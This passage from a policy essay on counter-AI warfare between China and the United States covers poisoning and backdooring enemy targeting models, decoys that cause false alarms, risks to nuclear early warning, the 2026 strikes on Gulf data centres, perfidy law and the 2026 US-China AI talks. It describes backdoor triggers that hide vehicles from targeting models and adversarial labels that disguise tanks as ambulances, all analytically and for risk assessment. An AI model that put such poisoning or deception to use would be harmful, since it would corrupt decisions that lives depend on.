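An attacker usually has to start poisoning data and probing the enemy's software in peacetime. It might send aircraft towards a coastal radar on several courses and record what the defenders do each time. This could look to the defenders like a rehearsal for a raid. They might put their missile batteries on alert, and the attacker might see the batteries moving and raise its own readiness.

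Xu and Yang foresaw a similar problem with unmanned systems. In their view, underwater drones, aircraft, near-space vehicles and autonomous software in computer networks all make reconnaissance hard to distinguish from attack, so an opponent could mistake their presence for an attack and respond with force.

However, states have tolerated much probing. Jia and Wang note that American electronic-warfare aircraft have collected signals around the Soviet Union, Russia and China since the Cold War, and that this data could in theory be used to train AI. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two governments settled the dispute without fighting. From the ground, flights that test an AI system's responses would look much like ordinary reconnaissance, so they probably add little to a risk that both sides already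 know how to manage.

Finding a backdoor is more alarming than finding that a document has been stolen, which could serve many peacetime purposes. A trigger that hides vehicles from a targeting model is almost only useful in a fight, so whoever finds it will wonder when the attacker planned to start one. Conti, who favours poisoning adversaries' data in peacetime, links the practice to "preparation of the environment", an American special-operations term for creating favourable conditions for later operations. He expects it to give the United States an advantage without overt escalation, but that depends on the victim not finding out.

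The victim may not know who planted the backdoor or how many others there are. An air force that finds one in one of the 20 AI models its drones use has to decide what to do about the other 19. When tensions are low, it can withdraw and retrain them. In a crisis, it may not be able to ground its drones for weeks, and some officers will want to use them before any more fail. A crisis is the worst time to discover a backdoor, and the attacker can't choose when the victim finds it.

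### Missing a real force and seeing a false attack

If a defender's software mistakes landing ships for ferries, the defender won't sound an alarm or fire a missile. The risk comes from the attacker, whose commander may be more willing to send a fleet he expects to go unnoticed. If the software reports an attack nobody has launched, the defender has a reason to shoot immediately, even if both governments want peace. The false report is the more dangerous error in a crisis that neither side wants to turn into a war, but missing a real force does the defender more harm once the other side has decided on war.

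A false alarm is also easier to cause, since a decoy needs to succeed only once. An attacker might well simulate a small attack to make coastal batteries switch on their radars and reveal their positions, though he would rarely want to simulate a major one. Red's dummy guns exposed Blue's artillery in much the same way at Zhurihe. During a tense week, batteries deceived like this might fire at a real target.

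How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how often false alarms occur. The table uses invented figures for warning software that detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm on a day without one | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
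| Crisis with decoys | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 17% |

Officers who don't know about the decoys will still treat the alarm as 95 per cent certain, rather than look for other evidence before acting as they would if they knew. PLA writers recommend exercises with deception as training for war, and these could therefore make a crisis safer too.

In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. An opponent trying to deceive such a system might simulate a more convincing number of missiles, and if the system responded automatically, nobody would have the chance to doubt the warning.

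### Sensors that also serve nuclear forces

An attacker could cause a nuclear false alarm without meaning to. Some radars and satellites warn of both conventional and nuclear missiles. If an attacker floods one of them with false contacts to cover a conventional strike, it also degrades the enemy's nuclear warning, and some of the false contacts may look like incoming warheads. The enemy might conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack and disperse or even fire them.

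Jia and Wang argued in 2020 that AI would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Neither side gains from a nuclear first strike if the other can still retaliate, so they asked whether AI would let an attacker destroy or intercept the retaliating weapons. They thought physical limits made this very unlikely. Drones with conventional warheads can't destroy a hardened silo or intercept an incoming warhead in the middle or final part of its flight. Drones would also struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels and every missile submarine in the ocean, because better software doesn't help if the sensor has received no signal.

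Jia and Wang add that a country whose forces can survive an attack doesn't need to launch on warning, that is, to fire its missiles before the enemy's land. Its leaders can wait to see whether an alarm is real, which would make a deceived sensor much less dangerous. But the Pentagon has since reported that the PLA is adopting a launch-on-warning posture, known in Chinese as "early warning counterstrike" (预警反击). If that is correct, Chinese leaders would have only minutes to recognise a false alarm, even if their forces could survive an attack.

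Jia and Wang concede that war could escalate by accident where nuclear and conventional forces are entangled. They quote an example from the Chinese arms-control specialists Zhao Tong and Li Bin, in which American underwater drones threaten China's missile submarines as well as its attack submarines. Even if the United States were targeting only the attack submarines, China might fear for its nuclear deterrent and respond forcefully, and the United States might misread the response as aggression. Software that mistook decoys for such drones could start the same sequence even if no drones were present.

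Deception can also make nuclear forces more secure. Jia and Wang list it among the obstacles to tracking these forces with AI. If American software can't distinguish a Chinese missile launcher from a lorry, the launcher is more likely to survive, and its crew has less reason to fire early. Deception that hides weapons is therefore less likely to endanger the nuclear balance than deception that corrupts warnings.

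Counter-AI warfare is a bigger problem for their argument about conventional war. They expect AI to help China and the United States destroy each other's bases, ships and command centres, which should deter both from fighting. But a government that thought it could blind the other's targeting software might expect to escape this destruction. It would be wrong about airfields and most headquarters, whose coordinates the enemy already has, but it might be right about some ships and mobile launchers.

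### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 are the closest thing to a real test of the hard kill against computing power that Kang and Li proposed. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian Shahed-136 drones hit two centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. A third centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, reportedly by a drone that struck nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain centre, but the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts all three as targets. Its *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres.

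People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, describes further Iranian attacks on Amazon's facilities in Bahrain in March and April. It also cites civil-society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. In July the Guard claimed a cruise-missile strike on what it described as Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

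The Hindustan Times reported in *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) that Amazon data centres in both Gulf states were still offline in mid-September. Markovic (2026) wrote in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had permanently lost data.

The military effect of the strikes is much less clear. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that outsiders did not know whether the centres served military purposes or whether the strikes had hindered any army's use of AI. Iranian state television said the strikes aimed to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, suggests other motives as well, such as hurting America's Gulf allies, using up air-defence missiles and imposing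 economic costs. The strikes show that drones can disable a data centre for months, but they are poor evidence that doing so weakens an army's AI.

They are also imperfect evidence about escalation, because Iran had already fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states on 28 February. More broadly, UNIDIR worries that an army might have to bomb neutral countries to cut off its enemy's computing power, because cloud companies spread their computers over many countries.

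In a war over Taiwan, the PLA might have to strike American bases in the region or the American mainland to destroy the computers that hold the Pentagon's cloud data. Just Security explains that the United States requires its cloud contractors to store this data within the country, unless the computers are on Pentagon premises or an official authorises another location. An attack on the mainland would be a far greater escalation than jamming a drone. It might also have little effect on the fastest fighting, because sending data over long distances takes time and armies therefore try to run urgent AI tasks near the front or on the weapon itself.

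The law of armed conflict permits an attack on a data centre if the centre makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances. A centre that runs targeting software during the war would normally qualify, but one where engineers trained the software beforehand would not, unless the army was still using the centre or planned to. An attacker in doubt must presume that the centre is civilian.

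Many data centres serve both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel hold that such a building is a military target as a whole, so an attacker need not weigh the loss of its civilian servers against the military gain. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must. This disagreement could matter for escalation, because a government that took the American and Israeli view might consider its strike limited while the victim saw it as an attack on its banks.

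### Delay and doubt

Deception can also prevent or postpone violence. In Chen's simulated air raid, the disguised airfield delayed the attackers until their commander cancelled the strike. Conti expects an army that distrusts its targeting algorithms to fall back on slower human decisions. He sees this as a military advantage for the United States, but it would also give both sides more time to notice a mistake. Tricking a drone into photographing the wrong lorry also does less damage than destroying its base with a missile, which might be the alternative.

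The writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expected attacks on data to slow an enemy's reactions and cause errors of judgement. In a crisis, delay gives diplomats time, but a government that misunderstands the situation may spend that time preparing the wrong response.

Doubt can lead people to act instead of waiting. A government that doubts a report of troops massing 300 kilometres away can send an aircraft to look, but a ship's captain with 90 seconds to respond to a possible missile has no time to check. If he thinks the alarm has a 17 per cent chance of being real, and counts the loss of his ship as 100 and a mistaken shot as 15, then holding fire has an expected loss of 17 and firing about 12, so he will fire even though the contact is probably harmless. If he counts a mistaken shot as 100, because the contact may be an airliner, he will hold fire.

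Doubt affects decisions most when there is time to check. Chen's simulation didn't test the harder cases, because Blue's commander could withdraw, and RAND's outdoor trials tested detectors but involved no commanders. Conti also accepts that an enemy may keep using a corrupted system because it still destroys things. If that system then killed civilians, the enemy, already suffering losses, might also blame the side that had corrupted it.

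### Ruses, perfidy and machines

The law of war allows a good deal of deception. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to trust that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that trust. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but customary law also forbids it to kill or wound by treachery.

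A pattern that makes software overlook a tank, or mistake it for a rock, is a lawful ruse because it doesn't exploit any legal protection. Making the software label the tank an ambulance is harder to classify. The treaty's ban concerns leading an adversary "to believe" that something is protected, and a classifier has no beliefs. On a narrow reading, nobody's trust has been betrayed if no person saw the image. But the officer who programmed a drone to spare ambulances did so because the law protects them, and the tank crew is exploiting his compliance. This second reading seems better, because under the first the ban would lose its force once armies automated the decision to hold fire.

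Whether using the false label is perfidy under Article 37 also depends on the consequences. A crew that uses the label only to survive a drone's search may not have committed perfidy, because it has not killed, injured or captured anyone by doing so. The case against the crew is much stronger if it uses the label to get close and then opens fire. Separate rules forbid misuse of the red cross and other protective emblems even if nobody is hurt, but their wording may not cover a computed pattern that no person would recognise as a red cross.

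The patches from China's rocket academy raise the same problem, because they were meant to make military equipment pass as civilian cars, and civilian vehicles are protected too. An untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong label, is easier to justify. If it produces the label "ambulance", its designer can say that this happened by chance. That defence fails if the designer tested the pattern and knew which label it usually produced.

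Disguising tanks as ambulances would endanger real ambulances. An army that lost soldiers to this trick might stop its drones from sparing anything labelled an ambulance, and its enemy would see the resulting deaths as deliberate. Making the enemy's software label a bus as a tank would not be perfidy, because it would involve no false claim to protection. But an army that knowingly steered enemy fire on to civilians would still violate its duty to spare them.

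### The US-China talks

At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The wording is nearly identical, except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. Neither announcement defines an incident. The Chinese side also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

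In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

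A rule requiring a person to approve any major response would help against a false alarm, but it would not protect the information that person relies on. An officer could approve a strike on the basis of forged radar contacts and still comply fully with the rule. The word "major" could also exempt air defence and small drone engagements, where machines react fastest and a larger crisis might begin.

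The incident channel would be most useful after an accident. If a decoy led a Chinese drone to fire on an American ship, Beijing could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Washington might not believe this, since a deliberate attacker could say the same, and Beijing might not want to hand over the drone's software logs to prove it. A government that found a backdoor would have less reason to call, because the call would tell the other side that its operation had failed.

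Nothing announced in September or reported from Shenzhen forbids either country to deceive, poison or disable the other's AI. A general ban would be hard to write because it would have to allow lawful camouflage and decoys. A promise not to interfere with nuclear early warning would be narrower and address the worst of the dangers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan saw signs that China might discuss rules for military AI, though at the United Nations it had supported only limited controls on autonomous weapons. Even a narrow promise would be hard to verify, because a radar operator who sees false contacts can't easily tell whether they come from an attack on nuclear early warning or from a jammer protecting a bomber.
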